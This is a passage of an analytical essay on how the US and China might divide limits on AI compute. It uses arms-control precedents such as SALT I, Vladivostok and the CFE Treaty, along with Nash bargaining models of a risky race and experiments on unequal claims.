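In a negotiation over compute, the two sides might similarly disagree about whether to equalise compute or the results each side gets from it. If Chinese developers needed more compute than American ones to achieve the same result, China could argue that equal treatment entitled it to more units. The United States would have trouble checking this claim, and China would not know how much the United States had already worked out. These circumstances resemble the condition in which a third of the students failed. Governments would probably face the same problem, though the percentages will not carry over because the students had only a few minutes and a few dollars at stake.

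### Unequal missiles in SALT I

The United States and the Soviet Union spent most of the 1970s arguing about how to compare their nuclear forces. In May 1972, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements. As NATO (1973) pointed out, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side the same small number of launchers for missile defence, while the Interim Agreement set large and unequal limits on offensive missiles.

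The equal limit was 200 defensive launchers per side, and neither had yet built that many. The Interim Agreement was essentially a five-year freeze on forces that were already large. It left the Soviet Union with 1,618 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States with 1,054, a ratio of about 3 to 2. Including submarine missiles, the totals were 2,358 and 1,710.

American officials accepted fewer launchers because the United States was ahead on other measures. The agreement did not cover bombers, of which the United States had more, or limit how many warheads each missile could carry. *Special SALT Brief* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, estimates that fitting missiles with several warheads would roughly double the warheads on the land-based Minuteman force, from 1,100 to 2,100. The notes give American warhead superiority as a particular reason why a proposal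 to reduce both sides to the same numerical levels had failed. The United States also had no plans to build more land-based launchers, while the Soviet Union was still building them.

Geography made the comparison harder. The United States had to defend allies overseas, while the Soviet Union's allies were its neighbours, as Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* explains. American aircraft in Europe could reach Soviet territory, but no Soviet aircraft were based next to the United States. Britain and France also had their own nuclear weapons, which Soviet negotiators wanted to include in the count. That dispute recurred in negotiations for decades, as Zubenko (2025) recounts in *The Issue of British and French Nuclear Arsenals*. The Soviets called their aim "equal security", which could justify more Soviet missiles as compensation for these disadvantages.

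### The Jackson amendment and Vladivostok

Few of these arguments were as easy to explain to American voters as the gap between 1,618 and 1,054. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted the agreements, knew that he could not defeat them. According to Arms Control Wonk (2009), he instead proposed an amendment so hard to oppose that it would pass overwhelmingly, strengthen the American position in the next talks, and give him a standard by which to criticise the result. In it, Congress asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of "intercontinental strategic forces" than the Soviet Union.

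Jackson's amendment was only a request, but it committed American negotiators to one meaning of equality, in effect setting both the ratio and which weapons to count. The word "intercontinental" left out most of the weapons the Soviets wanted to count, including shorter-range American aircraft in Europe.

Brezhnev and Henry Kissinger, the chief American negotiator, had a similar disagreement about missiles with several warheads. In a *Memorandum of Conversation* published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Kissinger argued that his proposal was generous because the United States would add only 100 such missiles while the Soviet Union could build up to 750. Brezhnev, unimpressed, asked on what basis the two sides would have equal rights. Kissinger had compared only future additions, leaving out the many such missiles the United States already had.

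In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford met near the Soviet city of Vladivostok and agreed that each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with several warheads. Their joint statement based the deal on "the principle of equality and equal security", which included both governments' preferred wording.

Each side gave up part of its idea of equality. The Soviets stopped insisting that American aircraft in Europe and the British and French forces count towards the total. The Americans let the Soviets keep about 300 very large missiles, of a kind the United States did not have, but asked Brezhnev to put multiple warheads on only 200 of them. In making this request, according to another *Memorandum of Conversation* from the Office of the Historian, the American side admitted that the difference between 200 and 300 had no strategic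 importance. It wanted the lower number for its symbolic value in the United States. Brezhnev objected that this would violate equal security.

The equal total required neither side to give up much. In data exchanged with the SALT II treaty in 1979, the United States declared 2,283 launchers and bombers and the Soviet Union declared 2,504. A ceiling of 2,400 would have made the Soviets cut about 4% and allowed the Americans to add 117. A 4% cut for both would have left the United States with about 2,192 and the Soviet Union with about 2,404. When two sides start this close, equal ceilings and equal percentage cuts lead to similar results. The choice between them would matter far more if the starting stocks were 90 and 10.

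Status may also have helped. Soviet leaders saw détente as formal recognition by their main rival that they led a superpower (Sokov 2019, *Arms Control During Detente*). Equal numbers made that recognition visible, and Brezhnev was willing to confront his own military over the Vladivostok framework. Chinese leaders might value an equal ceiling on compute for a similar reason, even if they could not reach it for years.

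Equality did not satisfy Jackson, who now objected that the ceilings were too high.

### Fifteen years of talks on Central Europe

The talks on conventional forces in Central Europe, which began in Vienna in 1973, are a harder test because the two sides started with more unequal forces. NATO estimated that it had 777,000 ground troops in the region and that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had 925,000. NATO proposed a common ceiling of about 700,000. On these figures, NATO would have had to withdraw 77,000 troops, or 10%, and the Pact 225,000, or 24%.

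The Pact proposed equal reductions. Each side would first withdraw 20,000 troops and then make further cuts of 5% and 10%. The proposal combined equal numbers with equal percentages, and either kind of cut would have preserved much of the Pact's lead. By NATO's estimates, a 15% cut by both alliances would have left the Pact ahead by about 126,000 troops, compared with 148,000 at the start.

NATO argued that the existing balance was dangerous, especially because Soviet reinforcements could arrive overland while American ones had to cross the Atlantic. The Warsaw Pact replied that the balance had kept the peace and that reductions should not give either side an advantage. Both positions were reasonable, and each favoured the alliance that held it.

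In 1976 the Pact declared that it had only 805,000 ground troops in the region, over 150,000 fewer than NATO then estimated. If the Pact was right, the two alliances were already nearly equal, and equal reductions would have almost the same result as a common ceiling. In 1978 the Pact accepted the common ceiling in principle, but by its own count it would need to withdraw only about 105,000 ground troops, rather than the more than 250,000 implied by NATO's count. The alliances had moved from disputing what was fair to disputing how many troops the Pact had, and they never settled that question.

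Two sides can in principle choose an equal ceiling without settling such facts, but NATO wanted agreed figures first. Without them, it could not tell how many troops the Pact would have to withdraw, or whether it had done so. The United States might also insist on agreed figures before accepting a common limit on compute.

The Vienna talks on Central Europe stopped in December 1983, along with both sets of nuclear talks. Carde (1984) wrote in *Counterforce Deadlock* that this brought arms control negotiations to a complete halt. The Vienna talks later resumed but ended in February 1989 without a treaty.

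### Equal ceilings in 1990

Less than two years later, NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). It covered the area from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains and gave each alliance the same ceilings, including 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces and 6,800 combat aircraft. It also limited any one country to 13,300 tanks. In practice this restricted the Soviet Union, which had far more tanks than any other member of either alliance.

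The two alliances had published very different counts of their tanks before the negotiations, partly because they included different categories. By either count, the Pact had to cut much more.

| Whose count | NATO's tanks | Pact's tanks | NATO's change to reach 20,000 | Pact's change to reach 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, November 1988 | 16,424 | 51,500 | May add 22% | Cuts 61% |
| Warsaw Pact, January 1989 | 30,690 | 59,470 | Cuts 35% | Cuts 66% |

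The Soviet army moved thousands of tanks east of the Urals before the signing, so it had to destroy fewer than these figures suggest. Even so, the Soviet Union accepted the kind of equality it had resisted in the 1970s, and on a much larger scale.

An equal ceiling was as conspicuous in 1973 as in 1990, so its prominence cannot explain the change. In his 1991 essay *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Robert Jervis attributed the success of arms control in those years mainly to changes inside the Soviet Union, and less to new technology, clever proposals or shifts in the balance of power.

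Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985, wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West. By 1987 the Warsaw Pact said that the side with more of a weapon should cut to the other's level. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw 10,000 tanks from Europe without waiting for a treaty. A government that has already decided to shrink its army loses much less by accepting an equal ceiling.

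Soviet leaders had also become less secretive. They had long feared that inspections would expose military sites and make their own citizens doubt the Soviet system. In the mid-1980s they reassessed how much secrecy they needed, which helped persuade them to accept intrusive inspections, according to Egel and Vaynman's *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (2021). The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a limit of zero for both countries, although the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. It was also the first of these treaties to require a full exchange of data and reliable verification that the weapons had been destroyed, and it encouraged later agreements, including CFE, according to *Nuclear Arms Reduction* by the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies. With inspectors on the ground, the two alliances no longer had to rely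 on each other's declarations.

Finally, the Pact was collapsing. Communist governments lost power across Eastern Europe in 1989, and by March 1990 the Soviet Union had agreed to withdraw its troops from Czechoslovakia and Hungary. The Soviet Union could no longer count on keeping its old advantage if it refused to sign.

The CFE Treaty is a precedent for deep cuts by the stronger side under an equal ceiling, but it gives only weak support to the hope that the United States would accept the same for compute. The Soviet Union agreed when its leaders had stopped valuing much of their numerical lead and were losing it anyway, whereas American officials currently say they need to keep their lead.

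### Principles before numbers

These cases broadly fit what Troitskiy (2019) found in *Focal Points in Arms Control*. He found traces of focal points in the numbers that negotiators chose, but warned against overstating their importance. The parties often disagreed about which salient principle should guide the talks. Once they settled on one, they often agreed on the number of weapons relatively easily. He also found that treaties supported by an agreed principle tended to be more stable.

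The Vladivostok meeting supports part of this. Once both leaders had accepted equal totals, they settled on 2,400 in two days. But the framework didn't become a treaty until June 1979, largely because the two sides disputed which weapons would count, and the US Senate never ratified it. The talks on Central Europe fit less well, because the Pact accepted a common ceiling in principle in 1978 and there was still no treaty more than ten years later. A principle seems to help only if it also settles what the parties will count and each side can check the other's count.

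It is also hard to tell how much a principle helps governments agree on numbers. A government may resist a principle because it dislikes the numbers that would follow, and accept it once those numbers become tolerable. The Soviet Union seems to have accepted equal ceilings for this reason. If so, agreement on the principle came just before agreement on the numbers but did not cause it.

Governments can also agree on a phrase without agreeing on what it means. Ford and Brezhnev both signed up to "equality and equal security" while disagreeing about which weapons it covered. In the preamble of START I, the 1991 nuclear treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union recognised that strengthening "strategic stability" was in both their interests, but that wording is weak evidence that they understood the idea in the same way. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) notes that American and Russian observers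 have argued that the two governments reached a better common understanding of it during the negotiations, and these observers may be right.

Some recent writers think that arms controllers pay too much attention to matching numbers. Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (2019) criticises treating arms control as a mainly technical way to stabilise deterrence by adjusting, for example, the relative numbers of weapons. She writes that this approach sometimes produced good proposals in the past but now hinders more than it helps. CGSR's *Closing the Gap* (2024), which is more concerned with American deterrence, also argues that the next agreement should look beyond simple numbers of launchers and warheads.

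Egel and Vaynman challenge the belief that states need rough parity before they will accept limits. Russia and the United States disagree about which weapons make them safer, so each might gain more by trading limits on different weapons than by accepting matching limits. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran exchanged two different kinds of thing, restrictions on its nuclear programme and relief from sanctions. China could likewise accept a lower limit on compute in return for something else, such as access to American chips or a relaxation of other trade restrictions.

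Such trades avoid the question of what "equal" means, but they are harder to defend in public. The administration had to cite bombers, warheads and building plans to justify the unequal launcher limits of 1972, which Jackson could attack in one sentence. A Chinese government that accepted a lower limit on compute would have the same difficulty with its own critics, who could quote the lower number.

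Egel and Vaynman reply that a weaker state may dislike an unequal agreement and still prefer it to the alternative. One of their examples is the Treaty of Versailles, which disarmed Germany after the First World War, but it is not an encouraging model because Germany had been defeated and later rearmed. The Interim Agreement is a better example because neither signatory had lost a war. According to an account of the debate in the archive of the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), the agreement's defenders justified the higher Soviet limits by comparing them with what the Soviet Union would probably have built over the next five years without an agreement, rather than with the forces each side had when SALT began.

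## How the fallback of racing shapes the split

Two decades before the debate over the Interim Agreement, the mathematician John Nash based a general theory of bargaining on what each side would have without a deal. In his theory, each side expects to get at least that much, and they bargain over the rest. A leader that expects to do well in a race can therefore hold out for more than half, even if an equal split stands out.

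### Nash's solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He represented their preferences with *utilities*, numbers that reflect which gambles a person would accept. If someone is indifferent between a certain outcome and a coin toss between two others, the certain outcome's utility is halfway between the utilities of the other two. The scale is arbitrary, so doubling all of one person's utilities changes nothing.

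Nash then set conditions on the deal that two such people would reach. They would not settle for a deal if another one was better for both. If they would choose a deal from a list, they would still choose it after some of the other deals were removed. And if their positions were exactly alike, they would gain equally, because neither is the better bargainer.

The only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If a deal gives them utilities *u* and *v*, and having no deal gives them *a* and *b*, this product is (*u* − *a*) × (*v* − *b*). The chosen deal is the *Nash solution*, and the pair of values *a* and *b* is the *disagreement point*.

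The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that each side gains 1 from the deal with the highest product of gains. If another deal's gains added up to more than 2, a lottery between the two deals could give a product above 1, so no such deal can exist. The proof then adds imaginary deals until the set of possibilities is the same for both sides, keeping every total at or below 2. In this symmetrical situation the two sides would choose a gain of 1 each, and removing the imaginary deals does not change that choice.

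In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects and have no money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. If Jack also gave up his hat, which is worth 2 to each of them, their gains would still total 17, but the product would fall to 42. Each person's utility scale is arbitrary, so these figures do not mean that Bill gains more than Jack. But if they can pay each other in money, and an extra dollar is always worth the same to each of them, the solution gives them equal profits.

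### A race that could end in catastrophe

Suppose a deal between the leader and the follower is worth 1 in total, and they can divide this value as freely as money. The leader gets a share *s* and the follower gets the rest. If they race instead, there is a probability *q* of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Otherwise one side wins everything, and the leader wins with probability 0.8. These numbers are invented, and we assume both sides agree on them, although real governments may well disagree about who would win.

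If *q* is 0.4, the race has a 60% chance of producing a winner. The leader's fallback is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, and the follower's is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. Together they can expect 0.6 from racing and 1 from a deal, so the deal adds 0.4. The Nash solution gives each side its fallback plus half of that gain, so the leader gets 0.68 and the follower gets 0.32.

Multiplying the gains confirms this. At 68 to 32, each side gains 0.2, so the product is 0.04. At 60 to 40 the gains are 0.12 and 0.28, and at 76 to 24 they are reversed, so the product is only about 0.034 in both cases.

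An older theory, which Frederik Zeuthen proposed in 1930 and John Harsanyi later developed, gives a more intuitive reason for the same answer. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes it as a series of concessions. Suppose the leader demands 80 and the follower offers 60. The leader can take 60 for certain or hold out for 80, at the risk of a race worth 48 to it. It should hold out if the chance of a breakdown is below about 63%. The follower can take 20 for certain or hold out for 40, at the risk of a race worth 12 to it, and should hold out if the chance is below about 71%. The leader will accept less risk, so it makes the next concession. Further concessions made in this way lead to a split of 68 to 32.

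When *q* rises to 0.8, the fallbacks shrink to 0.16 and 0.04 and the split becomes 56 to 44. As *q* approaches 1, the split approaches 50 to 50. In general, the leader's share is 0.8 − 0.3*q*. A higher risk of catastrophe makes the split more equal because it reduces the fallback more for the side that expected to win. Raising *q* from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the leader's fallback by 0.32 and the follower's by 0.08.

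This gives the two sides opposite incentives when they describe the danger of racing. The follower gets better terms if both believe that racing is very dangerous, while the leader gets better terms if it seems unafraid. By September 2026, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But public statements are poor evidence of how much either government fears a race, since an American government that privately thought *q* was 0.8 could still bargain as if it were 0.4.

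The deal in this example removes the risk entirely, which no real limit on compute would do. If a deal still carried a 20% risk of catastrophe, it would be worth 0.8 instead of 1. With *q* at 0.4, each side would gain only 0.1, and the leader would get 0.58 of the 0.8, or about 73%. So the better both sides expect an agreement to work, the more equal the split it supports.

### If racing means leaving the talks

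The Nash solution depends heavily on which fallback is used as the disagreement point. A fallback may be what each side receives while talks continue without a deal, or it may be an *outside option*, which a side receives only if it ends the talks for good. These two kinds of fallback can lead to very different splits, though economists used to treat them alike.

Suppose first that neither side can race and that they take turns making offers. They get nothing until they agree, and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10%. A side that rejects an offer can make its own in the next round, so the other side must offer it 90% of what it would keep in that round. The first side to make an offer therefore keeps about 53%, and the other accepts 47%. Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that rational bargainers in this kind of game would agree immediately. If the rounds are very short, the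 advantage of going first disappears and two equally patient sides split the value evenly.

Patience affects the split because the side that loses more from delay gets less. If the follower lost 2% a month from delay and the leader lost 1%, the leader would get about two-thirds of what they are dividing.

Now suppose either side can leave the talks to race. With *q* at 0.4, the leader would get 0.48 by leaving and 0.5 by staying, so the follower can ignore a threat to leave, and the split remains 50 to 50. With *q* at 0.2, the leader would get 0.64 by leaving. The follower must match this but has no reason to offer more, so the split is 64 to 36. The Nash solution with racing as the disagreement point would be 74 to 26.

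| Probability of catastrophe | Leader's and follower's fallbacks | Split if racing is the disagreement point | Split if racing is an outside option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 80 to 20 | 80 to 20 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 and 0.16 | 74 to 26 | 64 to 36 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 and 0.12 | 68 to 32 | 50 to 50 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 and 0.08 | 62 to 38 | 50 to 50 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 and 0.04 | 56 to 44 | 50 to 50 |

As an outside option, racing affects the split only when *q* is below 0.375. Above that, the leader would still be four times as likely as the follower to win a race, but this advantage would not help it in the negotiations.

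*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connects games like these to Nash's theory. It considers two reasons to settle: the sides might lose by waiting, or the talks might break down after any refusal. In both cases, as the pressure to settle becomes very small, the outcome approaches a Nash solution, if the analyst uses the right disagreement point. When the main pressure is delay, that point is what the sides receive during an endless stalemate. When it is the risk that some outside event will end the talks, the point is what they would receive after the talks end.

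For example, if each refusal carries a 5% chance that the talks will collapse into a race, and *q* is 0.4, the leader gets about 68.5% when it makes the first offer and 67.5% when the follower does. As the chance of collapse shrinks, both figures approach the 68% that the Nash solution gives. Unlike the outside option, a collapse can start the race even if neither side wants it or chooses to leave, so the follower cannot dismiss the race as an empty threat.

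The two methods also make different predictions about ordinary bargaining. Suppose two people are dividing £7, and one of them can leave with £4. If the £4 is his disagreement point, he gets that plus half of the remaining £3, or £5.50. If it is an outside option, he gets just £4. If he could leave with only £2, the predictions would be £4.50 and £3.50. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared the two methods in *An outside option experiment* and found that the outside-option prediction did well against the disagreement-point prediction.

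Other experiments suggest that fallbacks matter less to real people than Nash's theory implies. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), players earned their fallbacks instead of receiving them at random. About a quarter of the time, one player's fallback was more than half of the money, so that player would have lost by agreeing to an equal split. Players still responded less to their bargaining positions than the theory predicted. This is some reason to expect a real split to be closer to equality than 68 to 32, although governments have more time than students to work out what their positions are worth.

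### Racing while talking

For the United States and China, racing is closer to a disagreement point than to an outside option, because both countries keep building AI while they talk. Ending the talks would let either side do little that it isn't already doing.

Binmore and colleagues argue that in wage talks during a strike, the disagreement point should be what the workers and the firm receive while the strike lasts. Another job matters to the workers only if it would pay more than the deal they could get by staying. In the same way, the relevant fallback for two governments negotiating a limit on AI is what they receive during another month without one, which for now means a month of racing.

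But a month of racing mostly brings a side closer to a prize that it might win years later. If both sides would rather have benefits sooner, the leader's position is weaker than the simple Nash calculation suggests. Binmore and colleagues give a formula for this effect. Suppose the race ends at a rate of 20% a year, and both governments discount the future at 5% a year. With *q* at 0.4, each side's prospects in the race are worth 80% of their value in the simple calculation, and the split is 64 to 36 instead of 68 to 32. The leader gets even less if both sides expect a longer race. If the race ends at a rate of only 5% a year, the split is 59 to 41.

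If the two governments agreed to stop building while they negotiated, either would have to break off the talks to race, so racing would become an outside option. At *q* = 0.4, the leader's share could then fall from 68 to as little as 50. This gives the follower good reason to ask for a pause before discussing numbers, and the leader good reason to discuss the numbers first.

The leader's share would probably fall less in practice, because the 50 to 50 result assumes that both sides get nothing during a pause. Each side would actually keep using the chips it already had, and the leader would have far more of them. The two sides would be in roughly equal positions only if the pause covered using chips as well as making them.

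The outside-option result also depends on seemingly minor details. It assumes that a side can leave only after hearing an offer from the other, so there is always a last chance to save the talks. Avner Shaked showed that if a side could instead leave as soon as its own offer was rejected, there would be several possible outcomes, and in some of them a threat to leave unless that offer was accepted would work. Real diplomacy has no fixed rules about when a side can leave, so 50 to 50 is not a reliable prediction even when racing is an outside option.

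### From shares of value to shares of compute

These percentages are shares of a deal's value, so converting them into limits on chips requires knowing how value rises with compute. Suppose the leader should get 68% of the value, about 2.1 times the follower's share. If value rises with the square root of compute, the leader needs about 4.5 times as much compute as the follower, or 82 units out of 100. If value rises with the square of compute, the leader needs only about 1.5 times as much, or 59 units. The same bargain could therefore look like a freeze with modest adjustments or like a nearly equal ceiling.

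A deal could also transfer value without transferring compute. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (April 2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib proposed that the two countries develop the best AI models together, so that neither could use them to dominate the other. They pointed out that sharing a finished model costs its owner almost nothing, because it is only computer code. But they also wanted the countries to split the compute for running the models roughly equally, since a country with 10,000 times less compute could run 10,000 times fewer copies. Sharing models would not by itself make up for a very unequal limit on compute.

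### Attitudes to risk

The calculations so far assume that a government values a 50% chance of winning everything as much as a guaranteed half. A cautious government would prefer the guaranteed half. Suppose a cautious government values any share at its square root, so that it would accept a guaranteed quarter in place of a 50% chance of everything. The table shows how this changes the result, with racing as the disagreement point and *q* still at 0.4.

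| Who is cautious | Least the leader would accept | Least the follower would accept | Nash split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 48 | 12 | 68 to 32 |
| Both | 23 | 1 | 66 to 34 |
| Only the leader | 23 | 12 | 53 to 47 |
| Only the follower | 48 | 1 | 79 to 21 |

When both sides are cautious, many more deals become acceptable but the split hardly changes. When only one side is cautious, that side gets a much smaller share. A leader that dreaded losing its position might agree to a nearly equal split, while a follower that dreaded permanent domination might settle for about a fifth.

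Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that fear of losing should lead close rivals to call off a race. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts at the beginning, may sensibly run. If both start at the beginning, they should agree to cancel the race.

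Their argument needs at least one side to be cautious. If neither is, the total gain from a deal in the example above is simply *q*, however close the race. But suppose both are cautious and there is no risk of catastrophe. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, it would accept no less than 64 and the other side no less than 4, which leaves 32 to bargain over. With even chances, each would accept as little as 25, leaving 50. At 95 to 5, less than 10 would be left.

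On this reasoning, the American lead in compute makes a deal less attractive to Washington, unless it also fears catastrophe. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that some races have momentum, meaning each step ahead is worth more than the last, which would give a leader another reason to continue. They were writing just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to bring China close to the American frontier. But with ten times as much compute as China, the United States may see itself as the runner half a mile from the finish.

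Economists also disagree about whether Nash's conditions are the right ones. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975, and *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* offers new derivations of both. Their rule gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could make without pushing the other below its fallback. When neither side is cautious and *q* is 0.4, each side's largest possible gain is 0.4, so the split is again 68 to 32. If only the follower is cautious, their rule gives 78 to 22, while Nash's gives 79 to 21. In this example, the choice between the two solutions matters much less than whether racing is a disagreement point or an outside option.

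### Threats that change the fallback

Nash's 1950 paper on bargaining assumed that neither side could affect the other without its consent. But rival powers can make each other's fallbacks worse. Nash dealt with such cases in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, which RAND issued in 1950, with a better-known version following in 1953.

In the 1953 version, each side first makes a binding threat about what it will do if they fail to agree. The two threats together determine the disagreement point, from which the sides then bargain. Each side wants a threat that improves its own final share, even if carrying it out would be painful.

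When the sides can divide value like money, the leader's share is half of the total plus half of the difference between the two fallbacks. A threat therefore helps the side that makes it if carrying it out would hurt the other side more. Suppose that *q* is 0.4 and the leader threatens to cut off trade, which would lower its own fallback by 0.03, to 0.45, and the follower's by 0.08, to 0.04. The leader's share then rises from 68% to 70.5%. If the two sides reach a deal, the leader never has to carry out the threat.

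The follower can make a threat too. If it could retaliate in a way that lowered the leader's fallback by 0.08 and its own by 0.03, the fallbacks would become 0.37 and 0.01, and the split would return to 68 to 32. Neither side would have gained anything, but if they failed to agree, they would now lose 0.62 between them instead of 0.4.

Something like this happened in 2025. The United States closed a loophole that had let subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms buy restricted goods, and China responded by limiting exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. On 30 October, according to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025), each country suspended its measure in exchange for the other doing the same.

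Nash's account relies on threats being binding, but Binmore and colleagues share Schelling's doubts that bargainers can often commit themselves in this way. Without a commitment, the other side can dismiss a threat as bluster unless carrying it out will be worthwhile when the time comes. They also describe a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford in which neither side knows, when it makes its demand, how large the penalty for backing down will be. Talks in this model can fail, and strengthening commitments with larger penalties doesn't necessarily make failure less likely.

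### The threat of throttling China

Goldstein and Salib returned to the subject in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* in October 2026, days after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of frontier AI. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal to pace AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to use the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal.

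Under Nash's theory, a follower has no reason to reject second place. At *q* = 0.4, the follower would rather have 32 than race for an expected 12. China might still refuse if its leaders cared about rank itself or feared that a stronger rival would later break the agreement. If they insisted on at least 50, the leader would sign only when its own fallback was worth 50 or less. That requires *q* to be at least 0.375, so no deal would be possible at *q* = 0.2.

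Throttling might not help if China insisted on parity however badly it expected to do in a race, because worse prospects would not persuade it to accept less. The threat of throttling would work better if China refused second place because it hoped to win. Cutting its chances could then make it willing to accept less, and the United States could offer not to throttle in exchange for a limit.

The threat's effect also depends on what the United States would restrict. A general cut in trade would hurt both economies, so China could reasonably doubt that Washington would go through with it. Cutting off chips could help the United States win the race. If it raised the leader's chance of winning from 80% to 90%, the fallbacks at *q* = 0.4 would be 0.54 and 0.06, and the split would be 74 to 26. China would find this threat easier to believe. But it might not believe a promise to end the restrictions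 after a deal, because a government that gains from them has a reason to keep them.

Recent American policy makes even the chip threat less convincing. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and its competitor AMD resume selling some advanced chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) recounts that the president had first asked for 20%. In December he approved sales of more powerful chips for a 25% stake. Taking a share of the sales gives the government a reason not to stop them. The tighter chip restrictions of November 2026 make the threat more convincing, but the policy is still unsettled. On 2 December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described Washington as choosing between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, and judged something in between more likely than either.

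China may also lose less from a cut-off than the United States hopes. When Trump announced the December sales, Chinese authorities were reportedly planning to limit purchases of some of the approved chips and exclude them from subsidy programmes, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). Threatening to withhold chips gives the United States little leverage if China is already declining to buy them. It was also unclear how much the existing controls had slowed Chinese technology, according to Fortune (2025). However, the estimates of Huawei's output suggest that China would find it hard to replace American computing power if its developers wanted it.

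Wider trade restrictions would be expensive for the United States. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul (2026) warns that a sharp separation of the two economies would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. China could choose who bears some of the losses. In autumn 2025, while trade talks were stalled, American farmers were missing out on billions of dollars of soybean sales to China, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. In Nash's theory, a threat that would hurt the side making it can still be worth making, but only if it would hurt the other side more.

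In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) objects to any such bargaining. She wants to keep AI talks separate from the rest of the economic contest, and writes that "Existential risks can't become bargaining chips." Her aim, more modest than a limit on compute, is for each government to understand what the other fears about AI and how it is managing the danger. Trade threats could make that harder, since the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian had already warned that safety talks might be another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

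Keeping trade out of the talks would reduce that suspicion, but it would also stop the United States from offering China access to chips or markets in return for a lower limit. An offer to relax existing controls would raise fewer fears of containment than a threat to add new ones. But in Nash's calculation, a control that the United States would lift only as part of a deal lowers China's fallback just as a threat would.

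## When unequal ratios are accepted

A follower that expects to lose a race may accept less than half, but it still has to decide how much less. The two sides can agree on something to measure and use the result to set the ratio, so that neither has to admit that it gave way. They usually measure what each side already has. Climate negotiators use the term *grandfathering* for setting future limits in proportion to present or past levels.

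### A claim with no force behind it

In *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, Gächter and Riedl (2003) tested whether people would respect an unequal claim that nobody could enforce. They asked 45 pairs of students in Vienna to imagine that they ran the two departments of a firm. Each student took a 16-question general knowledge quiz. The firm's policy was to pay the better performer 1,660 points and the other 830. Each pair then rolled dice, with an 11 in 12 chance that the salary budget would fall from 2,490 points to 2,050, too little to pay both claims. The two students had 15 minutes to negotiate a new division over a computer network. If they failed to agree, neither got any of the money.

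Winning the quiz gave a student no bargaining power. Either student could block a deal, and both would then get nothing, so the Nash solution is an equal split. In earlier experiments with similar symmetrical bargaining, almost every pair had split the money equally. Here only 11% of agreements were equal. The winner received 60.5% on average, and the most common agreement gave the winner two-thirds, the same proportion as in the original claims.

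Before the bargaining, the researchers privately asked each student what split a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. On average, winners said the winner should get 64%, and losers said nearly the same, 61.6%. Of the 28 messages losers sent about fairness, 13 argued that the better performer deserved more.

The claims did not remove all conflict. Seven of the 44 pairs who bargained for real money failed to agree. Among the pairs who did agree, those with conflicting ideas of a fair share took about 12 minutes, and the others took about 7. In a second version, 22 more pairs gave their views on fairness before they took the quiz. The winner received 62.3% on average in their agreements, so the first result did not depend on students knowing whether they had won when they said what was fair.

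In the earlier experiment with aces, about half of the players claimed an equal share even when one of them had contributed three of the four cards. The quiz players were much more willing to accept inequality. They could talk to each other, which the card players could not, and the firm's policy had already set a 2 to 1 ratio. But the quiz also tested everyone on the same questions, whereas the cards were dealt by chance. People probably respect an unequal starting point more when they think both sides had a fair chance to do well.

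### Stopping where the navies stood

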